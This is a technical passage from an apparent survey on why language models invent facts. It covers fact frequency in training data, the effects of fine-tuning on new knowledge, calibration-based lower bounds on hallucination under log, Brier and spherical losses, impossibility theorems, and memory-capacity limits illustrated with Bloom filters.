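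Newer work also finds that models answer more accurately about facts that appear more often in their training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a small language model, on questions whose answers appear in its pretraining corpus. Without access to documents, the model was more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on questions with one to five. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026), retrieving a related pretraining document and putting it in the prompt substantially improved performance on questions with few such documents, so the model had failed to retain or recall information that was in its corpus. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models respond to questions about nonexistent concepts much as they do to questions about rare ones.

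### When a model begins to invent

In a real corpus, rare facts differ from common ones in many ways besides frequency. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues controlled for these differences in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) by using biographies of invented people. Each person had six randomly chosen attributes, such as a birthplace, an employer and a university course, so a model could not deduce one from another. They trained a small transformer with 44 million parameters and tested it on newly worded biographies of people in its training data, so that memorizing sentences would not help.

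The network learned in three phases. It quickly learned how common each attribute was in the whole population. Its performance then stopped improving for a period roughly proportional to the number of people, while it learned to look back at the person's name when predicting an attribute. It began to learn facts about individuals only after this period.

At almost the same time, the network began inventing facts about people who were not in its training data. Zucchet and colleagues measured this with the log loss on 16,000 such people. Suppose a birthplace can be any of 100 equally common cities. For an unseen person, the best possible prediction is 1% for each city, which gives a log loss of 4.6. A model that instead puts 50% on one city and divides the rest evenly has an average loss of about 5.2. The network's loss on unseen people was close to that of the best possible prediction during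 the first two phases and rose above it soon after the third phase began.

These errors have a different cause from those in the theorem. All the training biographies described people from one fixed population, so a model could be calibrated on such text without ever describing anyone else. Cross-entropy did not directly constrain the network's predictions for unfamiliar names, and neither would the Brier or spherical loss. However, the network was less confident about people outside the training population than about those in it, so its probabilities still gave some indication of which answers to trust.

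Frequency also affected what the network learned. In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as everyone else. By the end of training, the network was confidently correct about the celebrities but got only about half of the other people's attributes right. Yet some imbalance helped when training was short or the population large, because frequent repetition of the same people ended the second phase sooner. The best schedule trained on a subset of people first and on everyone afterward. With 128,000 people, the network reached 95% accuracy, whereas learning only 83,000 of them and guessing at the rest would have given about 63%.

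### Adding facts after pretraining

Zucchet and colleagues found that teaching a model new facts during fine-tuning damages what it already knows. When they fine-tuned their network on new people, its knowledge of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on the less common people from the original population did not cause this collapse, and it raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

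The same problem arises in a full-sized language model, as Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each of a large set of factual questions 170 times, using ten different prompts. With each prompt, the model gave its most likely answer once and 16 sampled answers. They called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and divided the rest into three groups by how reliably it did. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of examples from each group and tested it on other questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first when training stopped at its best point (usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and then after 50 passes:

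| Fine-tuning examples | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Best-known facts, best point | Best-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Right only when sampling | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

A model trained for 50 passes on facts it did not know lost more than 40 percentage points of accuracy on questions it had previously answered correctly every time. The test questions did not overlap with the training examples, so the model had not simply replaced one answer with another.

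The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and they did harm mainly once it had learned them. In experiments that mixed known and unknown examples, a simple formula described test accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the share of training examples that cover known facts and that the model has learned to answer, and *u* is the same share for unknown facts. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points. A similar formula held for types of questions absent from the fine-tuning data, which suggests that the model had learned to answer without grounds more generally. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier evidence for a related mechanism, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

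Gekhman and colleagues found three ways to limit the damage: stopping training early, removing the unknown examples, or changing the answers to those examples to "I don't know". With half the examples unknown, the ordinary model answered every question and got 43.0% right at its best point, falling to 38.8% after 50 passes. The model trained to abstain answered 58.7% of the questions at its best point and got 61.8% of those right. Overall, it answered fewer questions correctly (36%), but it answered only 22% wrongly, compared with 57% for the ordinary model at its best point. The study tested only one language model and only short answers.

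The report on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) cites evidence that intensive training on new facts can increase hallucination. The model's developers therefore teach it facts during pretraining, with factual web pages as a separate part of the corpus, and rely on search for rare and recent facts.

### The same bound applied to discoveries

Facts that appear once may also have a benefit. In their work on scientific discovery, Uzunoglu and colleagues use the bound of Kalai and Vempala to estimate how often a model will state something that is both new and true. Suppose that the chance of being true lies between α and β for every plausible unseen statement, and that the model wastes a share ρ of its new statements on implausible ones. With *M* for the monofact rate and *C* for miscalibration, and leaving out the smaller terms, they prove that

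$$\alpha(1-\rho)(M-C) \;\le\; \text{expected discovery rate} \;\le\; \beta(M+C)$$

under an additional assumption about how the model's probabilities separate plausible unseen statements from known ones. For a calibrated model with a monofact rate of 20%, an α of 10%, a β of 50% and a ρ of one half, between 1% and 10% of its statements should be discoveries.

Uzunoglu and colleagues ran an experiment on materials, in which a monofact is a combination of elements that appears only once. When they raised the monofact rate from 0% to 100%, the share of test materials that gpt-oss-20b found in 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. They found the same trend when models had to propose changes to DNA sequences.

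A more varied training set might have explained the result, so another test used the same 5,000 combinations of elements in every set of 10,000 examples. At a monofact rate of 0%, each combination appeared twice. At 40%, 4,000 combinations appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times. The number of discoveries still rose with the monofact rate.

Training the model on the same examples for three or five passes instead of one removed the trend. Calibration error increased with the monofact rate, and the discovery rate stayed roughly flat. In a bigram model, repeating the whole training set changes nothing, because all the counts grow in proportion. A neural network can memorize its examples over the extra passes, so repetition can make it miscalibrated even when every example appears equally often.

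### The missing experiment

These experiments varied the data, the amount of repetition or the stage of training, but not the loss. No published experiment appears to have compared cross-entropy with another strictly proper loss while holding the frequency of facts fixed. Kang and Hashimoto reduced invented details in headlines by changing the loss, but their method, loss truncation, is not a proper loss, and they did not control how often each fact appeared.

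Researchers could test the effect of the loss function by training identical networks on the biographies Zucchet and colleagues used, with a different loss for each network (log, Brier or spherical). They could tune the settings for each loss and vary how many people appear only once. They would need to measure calibration as well as invented facts because, under the theorem, equally calibrated models trained on the same data have the same minimum hallucination rate. A larger test could use OLMo 2, an open model with a searchable pretraining corpus. *LUMOS* (2026) has already identified entities that appear exactly once in that corpus.

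The losses might well produce different results in a training run of ordinary length. When a network gives the correct birthplace a probability of only 0.1%, the Brier and spherical losses produce a much weaker correction than the log loss. A network trained with either of them might therefore take longer to learn facts about individuals, especially those that appear only once in the training data. It might also stay longer in the phase in which its predictions about people it hasn't learned about are suitably vague.

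## Whether every proper loss forces some errors

No loss can teach a network an arbitrary fact that its training data doesn't contain, though a different loss might change how quickly it learns rare facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining with cross-entropy leads a model to make up such facts, even if every training text is true. They analyze only cross-entropy, but most of their argument also applies to other strictly proper losses.

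### Recognizing valid statements and generating them

Kalai and colleagues start from the idea that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. To make this precise, they use a language model as a classifier. They divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid statements *V* and errors *E*, and assume that the training data contains no errors. They then test the classifier on a task called Is-It-Valid, in which half the statements come from the same source as the training data and half are errors picked at random. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is the chance of picking any particular error at random from *E*.

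For any base model, they prove that

$$\text{generation error} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{classification error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta, \qquad \delta = |p(A) - q(A)|$$

The generation error is the share of statements the model generates that are false, and the classification error is the share of test statements that the classifier gets wrong. *A* is the set of statements that the classifier accepts. The calibration gap δ is the difference between the probability the model assigns to that set, $p(A)$, and the set's true probability in the source, $q(A)$.

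Suppose every text gives the birthday of one of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The training data covers 800 of the people. A model gives the 800 known birthdays 80% of its probability and spreads the other 20% evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the remaining 200 people. Each of these statements has a probability of one in 365,000, just below the threshold of one in 364,000, so the classifier rejects them all. It is wrong about a fifth of the valid statements in the test and right about all the errors, which gives a classification error of 10%. The calibration gap is zero. The generation error must therefore be at least 20% minus 0.3%, or 19.7%. The actual error is 19.9%.

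The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. For the valid statements that the classifier rejects, let *B* be the set of all rejected statements. The true probability of *B* is $q(B)$, all of it on valid statements, so these make up $q(B)/2$ of the test. The model gives *B* a total probability of at least $q(B) - \delta$. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of this is on valid statements, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest is on errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

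The bound is more general than the 2024 theorem on rare facts because it applies whatever causes the classifier's mistakes. One possible cause is a poor model. A trigram model has to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because both end with the same two words. If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", and the two prompts are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the bound for such multiple-choice questions that has no calibration gap, so neither a different loss nor more data would help.

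"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests that a similar weakness may explain why models miscount letters. When asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

### Arbitrary facts, with prompts and abstention

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues turn the general bound into one that depends on the training data. Each prompt, such as a question about somebody's birthday, has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers. Texts that contain the prompt sometimes give the correct answer and otherwise say "I don't know", which counts as valid. The singleton rate is the number of prompts that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With a probability of at least 99%,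 any training algorithm produces a model with

$$\text{generation error} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to prompt *c*.

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and no calibration gap, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% for a million examples, because the sampling term subtracts 11.8 percentage points. With 100 million examples, the bound rises to 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated model that would almost certainly err at most 20.1% of the time on the larger corpus, so the bound could not be much higher.

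A model's output for a prompt it has never seen answered cannot depend on the correct answer, so we can imagine that the answer is picked at random after training. The classifier will then be wrong half the time on average for that prompt, whatever it accepts or rejects. Twice its error is therefore the total probability of answered prompts that the training data missed, which the singleton rate estimates by the Good–Turing method.

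### The calibration gap as a slope

Both bounds subtract δ, so they say little about a badly calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. Suppose we multiply the probability of every accepted statement by a factor *s* and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average log loss becomes

$$L(s) = \log\bigl(s\,p(A) + 1 - p(A)\bigr) - q(A)\log s + \text{constant}$$

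and its slope at *s* = 1 is $p(A) - q(A)$. The size of the slope is exactly δ. If δ is not zero, some other value of *s* gives a lower loss.

Suppose the model in the birthday example is overconfident and gives the 800 known statements 90% of its probability instead of 80%. The slope is 0.1. Setting *s* to 0.44 brings their total back to 80% and lowers the loss by 0.044, but it also doubles the model's errors from 10% to 20%.

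Nakkiran and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why base models are often calibrated, but they scaled the probability of a model's most common answer instead of the probabilities of all statements above a threshold. The condition here is weaker than ordinary calibration because it concerns a single threshold. A model that gives every plausible statement the same probability also has a δ of zero, since its classifier accepts nothing. An auditor could estimate δ without knowing which statements are true, by comparing how often training texts and the model's texts exceed the threshold.

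### The same step with the Brier loss

Kalai and colleagues do not repeat this step for other losses, but we can work it out for the Brier loss. The average Brier loss is $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$ plus a constant. Scaling up the accepted statements changes each probability at a rate of $p_i(1_A(i) - p(A))$, where $1_A(i)$ is 1 if statement *i* is in *A* and 0 otherwise. The slope at *s* = 1 is therefore

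$$2\sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,p_i\,\bigl(1_A(i) - p(A)\bigr)$$

Each error is now multiplied by the model's own probability for the statement, so errors on very small probabilities have almost no effect. The table compares the slopes for two models that both give the accepted statements 90% of their probability when the true share is 80%:

| Case | Log loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| One question with two possible answers | 0.1 | 0.036 |
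| 800 known birthdays and 200 unknown ones | 0.1 | 0.000023 |

The log loss has the same slope in both cases, but the Brier loss is about 1,600 times steeper for the two-answer question. As with rare tokens, Adam can't correct this imbalance when both kinds of statement are in the same corpus. The weighted sum can also be zero when the calibration gap is not, so a model could be at a minimum of the Brier loss for this adjustment and still be miscalibrated.

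A different adjustment suits the Brier loss better. Suppose we add the same small amount *t* to the probability of every accepted statement and subtract an equal share of the total from every statement in the set. The errors $p_i - q_i$ add up to zero, so the subtraction has no effect on the slope, which is

$$2\sum_{i \in A} (p_i - q_i) = 2\bigl(p(A) - q(A)\bigr)$$

This is twice the calibration gap, ignoring its sign, so a model that no small additive shift could improve would have a gap of zero under the Brier loss too. But the slope is steeper partly because *t* is measured per statement. Correcting the overconfident birthday model requires a *t* of only about −0.000125 and lowers the Brier loss by about 0.0000125, compared with 0.044 for the log loss. Additive shifts are also awkward for a network with a softmax, where adding a constant to a raw score multiplies a probability.

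The two losses have the same optimum, but the Brier loss penalizes a model far less for missing it on rare facts. A model trained with the Brier loss for a limited time could therefore have a larger calibration gap, which would lower the guaranteed minimum number of errors but not necessarily the actual number. For example, the model would make more errors if it gave the known birthdays 70% of its probability instead of 80%.

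These figures treat a whole statement as one outcome. When a Brier loss scores each token separately, as in Shao and colleagues' translation experiments, the relevant probabilities for an unknown birthday are about 1/12 for the month and 1/30 for the day. The disadvantage is then smaller but still present.

### What every strictly proper loss rewards

A more general argument does not depend on slopes or on any particular loss. After seeing its training data, a learner still doesn't know the true distribution *q*, because many distributions could have produced the same data. In Bayesian statistics, the learner gives each of them a weight according to how plausible it is in light of the data. The weighted average is the posterior predictive distribution, $\bar q$. For any scoring rule *S*, the expected score of a prediction *p* is

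$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i q_i\,S(p,i) \,\Big|\, \text{data}\Bigr] = \sum_i \bar q_i\,S(p,i)$$

because the true probabilities enter the sum only as weights. The right side is the expected score of *p* when outcomes really follow $\bar q$. By the definition of a strictly proper rule, *p* = $\bar q$ is the only prediction that maximizes it. An ideal learner therefore makes the same predictions under the log, Brier and spherical scores, and it makes the same errors.

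Consider a person whose birthday is not in the training data. Suppose that 90% of texts with a question about somebody's birthday go on to state the correct date and the other 10% say "I don't know". The learner has no reason to prefer any date, so the posterior predictive distribution gives "I don't know" 10% and each of the 365 dates 0.25%. If we sample an answer from it, the model abstains 10% of the time, gives the right date 0.25% of the time and is wrong

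$$0.9 \times \frac{364}{365} \approx 89.8\%$$

of the time. The calibrated model in the proof of Kalai and colleagues does the same with prompts it hasn't seen answered. It abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random.

The model's rate of abstention comes from the people who wrote the training texts. They said "I don't know" 10% of the time because 10% of them did not know the date or would not give it. A strictly proper loss rewards the model for matching that rate, even though its knowledge differs from theirs. The model would say "I don't know" 10% of the time even about a person whose birthday it had memorized.

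Away from the optimum, the losses no longer agree. The table shows the excess loss of models that abstain too rarely or too often on the unseen birthday but are otherwise right to treat all dates alike:

| Probability of "I don't know" | False answers | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (optimum) | 89.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 98.7% | 0.144 | 0.008 | 0.045 |
| 99% | 1.0% | 3.82 | 0.794 | 0.011 |

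The log and Brier losses penalize near-constant abstention far more than near-constant guessing. The spherical loss does the opposite, because it only lightly penalizes a forecast that concentrates on the most likely outcome, and "I don't know" is much more probable than any single date. A model that could not learn the right mixture might therefore abstain more under the spherical loss.

However, this advantage depends on how the answers are worded. If every date started with the word "on" and the loss scored each token separately, the first token would be "on" with 90% probability and "I" with 10%. The spherical loss would then be 0.80 for the model that nearly always abstains and 0.005 for the one that nearly always guesses. So changing the loss is not a dependable way to make a model answer "I don't know" when it should.

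The posterior predictive argument applies to an ideal learner. A real network can do worse. Zucchet and colleagues found that their network became too confident about people outside its training data. The argument also does not establish how often a model has to guess. A model that has seen nearly every birthday would rarely have to guess one.

### Why the bound applies only to sampling from base models

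Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model does not have to hallucinate. They describe a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The system never errs, but their theorem implies that it has a large calibration gap as a model of its training data, because people who write about other subjects seldom reply "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala had made the same reservation about their own theorem in 2024.

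The errors in the birthday example come from sampling. If the system instead always gave the model's single most probable answer, the same calibrated model would abstain exactly when it should. For the unseen person, the most probable answer is "I don't know", at 10% compared with 0.25% for each date. For a person in the training data, it is the correct date, at 90%. This works as long as "I don't know" always has the same wording and makes up more than 1/366 (about 0.27%) of the texts. It can fail if the system picks the most probable token at each step, because it might start with "on" and then have to name a date.

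Real corpora rarely contain such admissions of ignorance, but the example shows that a calibrated model may contain the information needed to avoid an error even if sampling from it produces one. Developers can try to use that information in post-training, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the way most tests are graded discourages them from doing so.

### Impossibility arguments that do not assume calibration

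Guo and Li (2026) point out in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that, in the work of Kalai and colleagues, calibration forces a model to give probability to facts it has not seen. Several other papers argue, without assuming calibration, that hallucination is unavoidable. If they are right, a model might have to make errors whatever its loss.

One of these arguments uses scoring rules directly. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes a model as an auction in which internal components compete to influence the answer. Ideally, the components would report their knowledge truthfully, every relevant component would take part, the answer would be the best their knowledge allows, and the answer would express no more confidence than the components supplied. Karpowicz proves that these four properties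 cannot all hold when the components compete over a fact they share.

In a second version, the components output probabilities, and a strictly convex loss, such as log loss, scores them. The problem arises whenever two components give different probabilities to the token that occurs. Suppose one gives it 20% and the other 80%. Their log losses are 1.61 and 0.22, an average of 0.92. If the model averages the two forecasts, it gives the token 50% and has a loss of 0.69. Karpowicz counts this reduction in loss as confidence that the components did not supply.

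This result has little bearing on false statements. Karpowicz defines hallucination as this kind of excess confidence and acknowledges that a correct answer can also have it. In the version for transformers, dividing the same network into components differently changes the size of the excess without changing the network's output. The result also gives no reason to prefer one loss over another, since averaging has a similar effect under the Brier loss. With the same two forecasts and only two possible tokens, the average Brier loss is 0.68 and the loss of the averaged forecast is 0.50.

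Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli made a broader claim in 2024. By Karpowicz's account, they define hallucination as any disagreement between a computable model and a computable function that gives the correct answers, and show that no model can learn all such functions. A standard way to prove such a result is to list all possible models, number the questions, and define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong.

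The conclusion holds for any loss, any amount of data and any architecture, but a single wrong answer among infinitely many questions satisfies it. Suzuki and colleagues replied in 2025 that this kind of inevitability cannot explain the problems people have with real models, since enough good training data can make the probability of an error negligible. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues ask whether a model errs on any input, while Suzuki and colleagues ask how often it errs on the inputs it is likely to get. The second question matters more in practice, and it is the one the theorems about rare facts address.

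### What true examples alone cannot teach

Wu and colleagues do give an error rate in *No Free Lunch*. Their proof relies on a case in which the training data cannot help the learner choose between its two candidate models. Suppose statements are numbers between 0 and 1. One candidate generates random numbers from the lower half, and the other from the upper half. The true statements are all the numbers in one half and a huge but finite random selection from the other, and half of the training data comes from each. The candidate that generates numbers from the complete half is always right, and the other is always wrong because a random number has no chance of matching one of finitely many points.

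Unless a number appears twice in the training data, the data looks the same whichever half is complete, so no loss calculated from it can show which candidate to choose. Wu and colleagues make the finite selection so large that repeats are unlikely.

The argument depends on restricting the learner to these two options. (Learning theorists call such a restricted learner "proper", which has nothing to do with proper losses.) An unrestricted learner could avoid errors by copying its training data, so Wu and colleagues require it to be as informative as the source, for example by giving statements outside the training data as much probability as the source does. Their positive result for families with a finite VC dimension holds under this requirement, and the amount of data that guarantees a low error rate grows with the dimension. For arbitrary birthdays, the VC dimension equals the number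 of people, so more people require more data, which agrees with the theorems about rare facts.

They also note that a model close enough to a truthful source cannot err often. If the total variation between the two is 5%, at most 5% of the model's statements are false. This exposes a difference between the losses. By a standard result known as Pinsker's inequality,

$$\text{generation error} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(p,q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}$$

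so a model whose log loss on whole statements is within 0.02 of the minimum errs at most 10% of the time. The Brier loss offers no comparable guarantee when there are many possible statements. The calibrated model of the 1,000 birthdays errs 19.9% of the time. Its log loss is 1.18 above the minimum, which is a clear sign that something is missing, but its Brier loss is only 0.0002 above the minimum. A low Brier loss can therefore hide a high rate of invented facts.

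Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study a learner whose training data grows without limit. The learner sees valid strings from an unknown language, which is one of a known list of candidates. They call the learner consistent if it eventually generates only valid strings it has not seen, and they say it has breadth if it can eventually generate all such strings.

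Suppose the candidates are the set of all whole numbers and every set that leaves out exactly one number. After any amount of data, there are still numbers the learner hasn't seen, and any one of them might be forbidden. A cautious learner could write only numbers larger than any it has seen. It would eventually pass the forbidden number and never err again, but it would never go back to the smaller numbers it had skipped. To achieve breadth, a learner must include every unseen number that is allowed, and it can never be sure which ones are.

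Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if a learner cannot eventually identify the language from true examples alone, no model that generates text one token at a time can be both consistent and broad. This conflict arises for most interesting collections of languages. If breadth is not required, consistency is possible for every countable list of candidate languages, and the probability of failure falls exponentially with the amount of data.

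This trade-off resembles the one between forward and reverse KL divergence. Kalavasis and colleagues link breadth to a finite forward divergence and consistency to a finite reverse divergence. Cross-entropy therefore requires breadth, whereas a model trained with the Brier or spherical loss could omit rare text with little increase in loss. But omitting some text does not make the remaining text true, and a developer who wanted consistency would still need a way to decide what to omit.

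The definitions are also strict. A model is inconsistent if it gives even a tiny probability to a single false string, so every model with a softmax is inconsistent from the start. The theorem does not give the rate at which such a model will err. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open how much of a language a model must give up to keep its error rate below a given level.

They also show that a learner can be both consistent and broad for every countable list of candidates if it also sees examples labeled as invalid. In the example with whole numbers, the learner would eventually see the forbidden number labeled as invalid. Pretraining on true text provides no such labels, whichever strictly proper loss a developer chooses. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that human feedback in post-training can supply them.

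## False facts as a result of limited memory

The theorems on calibration concern facts missing from the training data, but a model might invent facts even if that data contained every true one. Its parameters hold a limited amount of information, and facts that follow no pattern have to be stored one by one. Guo and Li, in their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, ask what errors a model would still make if it used its limited storage as well as possible.

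### Telling facts from plausible non-facts

Guo and Li imagine a very large set of plausible statements, such as pairings of names with dates. A small random selection are facts, all of which appear in the training data. Every other statement counts as false, so a model with enough storage would never make a mistake. After training, the model receives a statement and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that the statement is a fact. Computer scientists call this task membership testing.

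Recording exactly which million statements out of 10<sup>15</sup> are true takes about 31 bits per fact, and the memory required grows with the number of plausible non-facts. With less memory, some errors are unavoidable.

The best-known example of such a memory is the Bloom filter, which Burton Howard Bloom introduced in 1970. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store an item, a program runs it through several hash functions, formulas that turn the item into seemingly random positions in the row, and sets the bits there to 1. To test an item, the program uses the same formulas and checks the bits at the resulting positions. If any of them is 0, the item is definitely not in the set. If all are 1, the item is probably in the set, but other items may have set those bits. A Bloom filter therefore never rejects an item it has stored, but it accepts some items that were never stored,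 about 0.8% of them if it has 10 bits per stored item.

### The minimum number of bits per fact

The main theorem of Guo and Li gives the least memory that any such system needs. Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of the model's scores on facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution of its scores on non-facts. When the facts are numerous but make up a tiny share of all plausible statements,

$$\text{bits per fact} \;\ge\; \min_{\mu_K,\,\mu_N} \mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N)$$

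with logarithms to base 2. The minimum is over all pairs of distributions that keep the errors on facts and non-facts within chosen limits. The bound is tight, because some systems come arbitrarily close to it.

We can see where the KL divergence comes from by imagining a long list of random functions, each of which accepts any given statement, true or false, with probability *q*. We search the list for a function that accepts all *n* facts and store only its position. Each function accepts them all with probability $q^n$, so we would have to search about $1/q^n$ functions, and storing the position takes about $n \log_2(1/q)$ bits. The function we find still accepts a share *q* of the non-facts, because the search ignored them. With 10 bits per fact, *q* is about 0.1%, an eighth of the Bloom filter's error rate. For scores between 0 and 1, the chance that a random function gives the facts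 the desired scores is about $2^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which leads to the general formula.

### The best use of memory under log loss

Suppose a log loss scores the model's confidence *x*. The loss is $-\ln x$ on a fact and $-\ln(1-x)$ on a non-fact. We might expect a model that is short of memory to forget some facts, or to give intermediate scores to statements it is unsure about. Guo and Li prove that the best strategy does neither. It gives every fact the same high score $x^*$, gives most non-facts a score of 0, and gives the remaining share *q* of non-facts exactly the same score as the facts. The KL divergence then reduces to $\log_2(1/q)$, so

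$$q = 2^{-\text{bits per fact}}$$

For example, suppose that the facts are birthdays, that plausible names vastly outnumber the people whose birthdays the model has seen, and that the model treats every pairing of a name with a date as a separate statement. For each person it has seen, there are 364 wrong dates:

| Bits per fact | Share of non-facts accepted | Wrong dates accepted per person |
|---|---|---|
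| 2 | 25% | 91 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 11.4 |
| 10 | 0.098% | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.0003 |

A system with 10 bits of memory per fact gives the wrong birthday for about 16% of the people it has seen, if its errors are independent and it picks at random from the dates it accepts. For an unfamiliar name, it has a 30% chance of accepting at least one date.

Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help, because facts and accepted non-facts all have the same score, $x^*$. A threshold at or below $x^*$ accepts them all, and a higher one rejects them all. Better calibration doesn't help either. With 364 non-facts counted in training for every fact, the best value of $x^*$ at 10 bits is 74%. There are 0.36 accepted false dates for each true one, so 74% of the statements with that score are true, and the model is already perfectly calibrated.

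### Forgetting facts instead of inventing them

The general theorem covers many measures of error, but Guo and Li solve it for only two. The other is a yes/no decision with separate limits on how many facts the system rejects and how many non-facts it accepts. If it recognizes a share α of the facts and accepts a share β of the non-facts, the memory it needs is

$$\text{bits per fact} = \alpha \log_2\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

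A system can now exchange one kind of error for the other. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, derive a convenient version of this limit:

$$\beta \;\ge\; 2^{-(R + h(\alpha))/\alpha}$$

where *R* is the number of bits per fact and $h(\alpha)$ is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability α. With 10 bits per fact, the best possible combinations for the birthdays are:

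| Facts recognized | Wrong dates accepted per person |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.00009 |

A memory that stores only half the facts has about twice as many bits for each one, and it almost never accepts a wrong date. So a system with limited memory can avoid inventing facts at a high rate if it is allowed to forget some. But reducing β to exactly zero in an unlimited universe of plausible statements would take infinite memory, unless the system rejected everything.

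The log loss rules out forgetting some facts to accept fewer false ones, because a forgotten fact would get a score close to 0 and an enormous penalty. The Brier loss limits the penalty to 1. Guo and Li do not solve the Brier case, but we can apply their method to it. With 10 bits per fact and 364 non-facts for every fact, the best memory under the Brier loss recognizes about 90% of the facts and accepts about 0.11 wrong dates per person, while the best memory under the log loss recognizes 100% and accepts 0.36. This difference depends on how training weights facts and non-facts. If it counted them equally, the Brier loss would also lead to almost no forgetting.

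The choice of loss can therefore affect how a model with too little memory fails. With either loss, the model accepts some falsehoods, but only the log loss makes it optimal to remember every fact, whatever the weights.

### Experiments with random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, which served as facts. Each training batch contained all the facts and an equal number of new random strings labeled as false. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters, or roughly 0.5 to 2 per fact.

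As predicted, some non-facts scored as high as the facts, most clearly when the facts' scores were tightly grouped. To measure efficiency, Guo and Li calculated the KL divergence between the two sets of scores and compared it with the theoretical minimum for the same losses. They put the excess at about 12%, which matches the figure in their appendix for equally weighted facts and non-facts. The appendix gives 20% when facts count four times as much. The excess was larger when facts were common, reaching 40% to 45% in runs where they made up 30% of all possible strings.

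Increasing the weight on facts made the networks recognize more facts but also accept many more non-facts. It reduced the information they stored from 1.81 to 1.58 bits per fact in the tabulated runs. Guo and Li therefore recommend that developers emphasize rejecting non-facts in training.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, on 10,000 facts of two kinds: random 13-digit ID numbers and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. For the ISBNs, they created false versions with realistic opening digits and valid check digits. They trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. In all twelve runs, the KL divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining made the model learn faster but did not noticeably improve its final efficiency, even on ISBNs.

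These results support the theorem's account of what the errors look like at a given level of storage. They do not explain why the models stored so little, because the theorem takes the amount of stored information as given.

### How much a language model can store

The usual estimate of storage capacity is about 2 bits per parameter. It comes from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which measured how much of several synthetic collections of facts a model could learn. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than the paper's estimate for English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Guo and Li's small transformers also stored close to 2 bits per parameter.

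Other measurements of capacity differ. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random data, which has no patterns to generalize from, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on another family of transformers and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. The capacity of one architecture under one training procedure is therefore a poor guide to that of another. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

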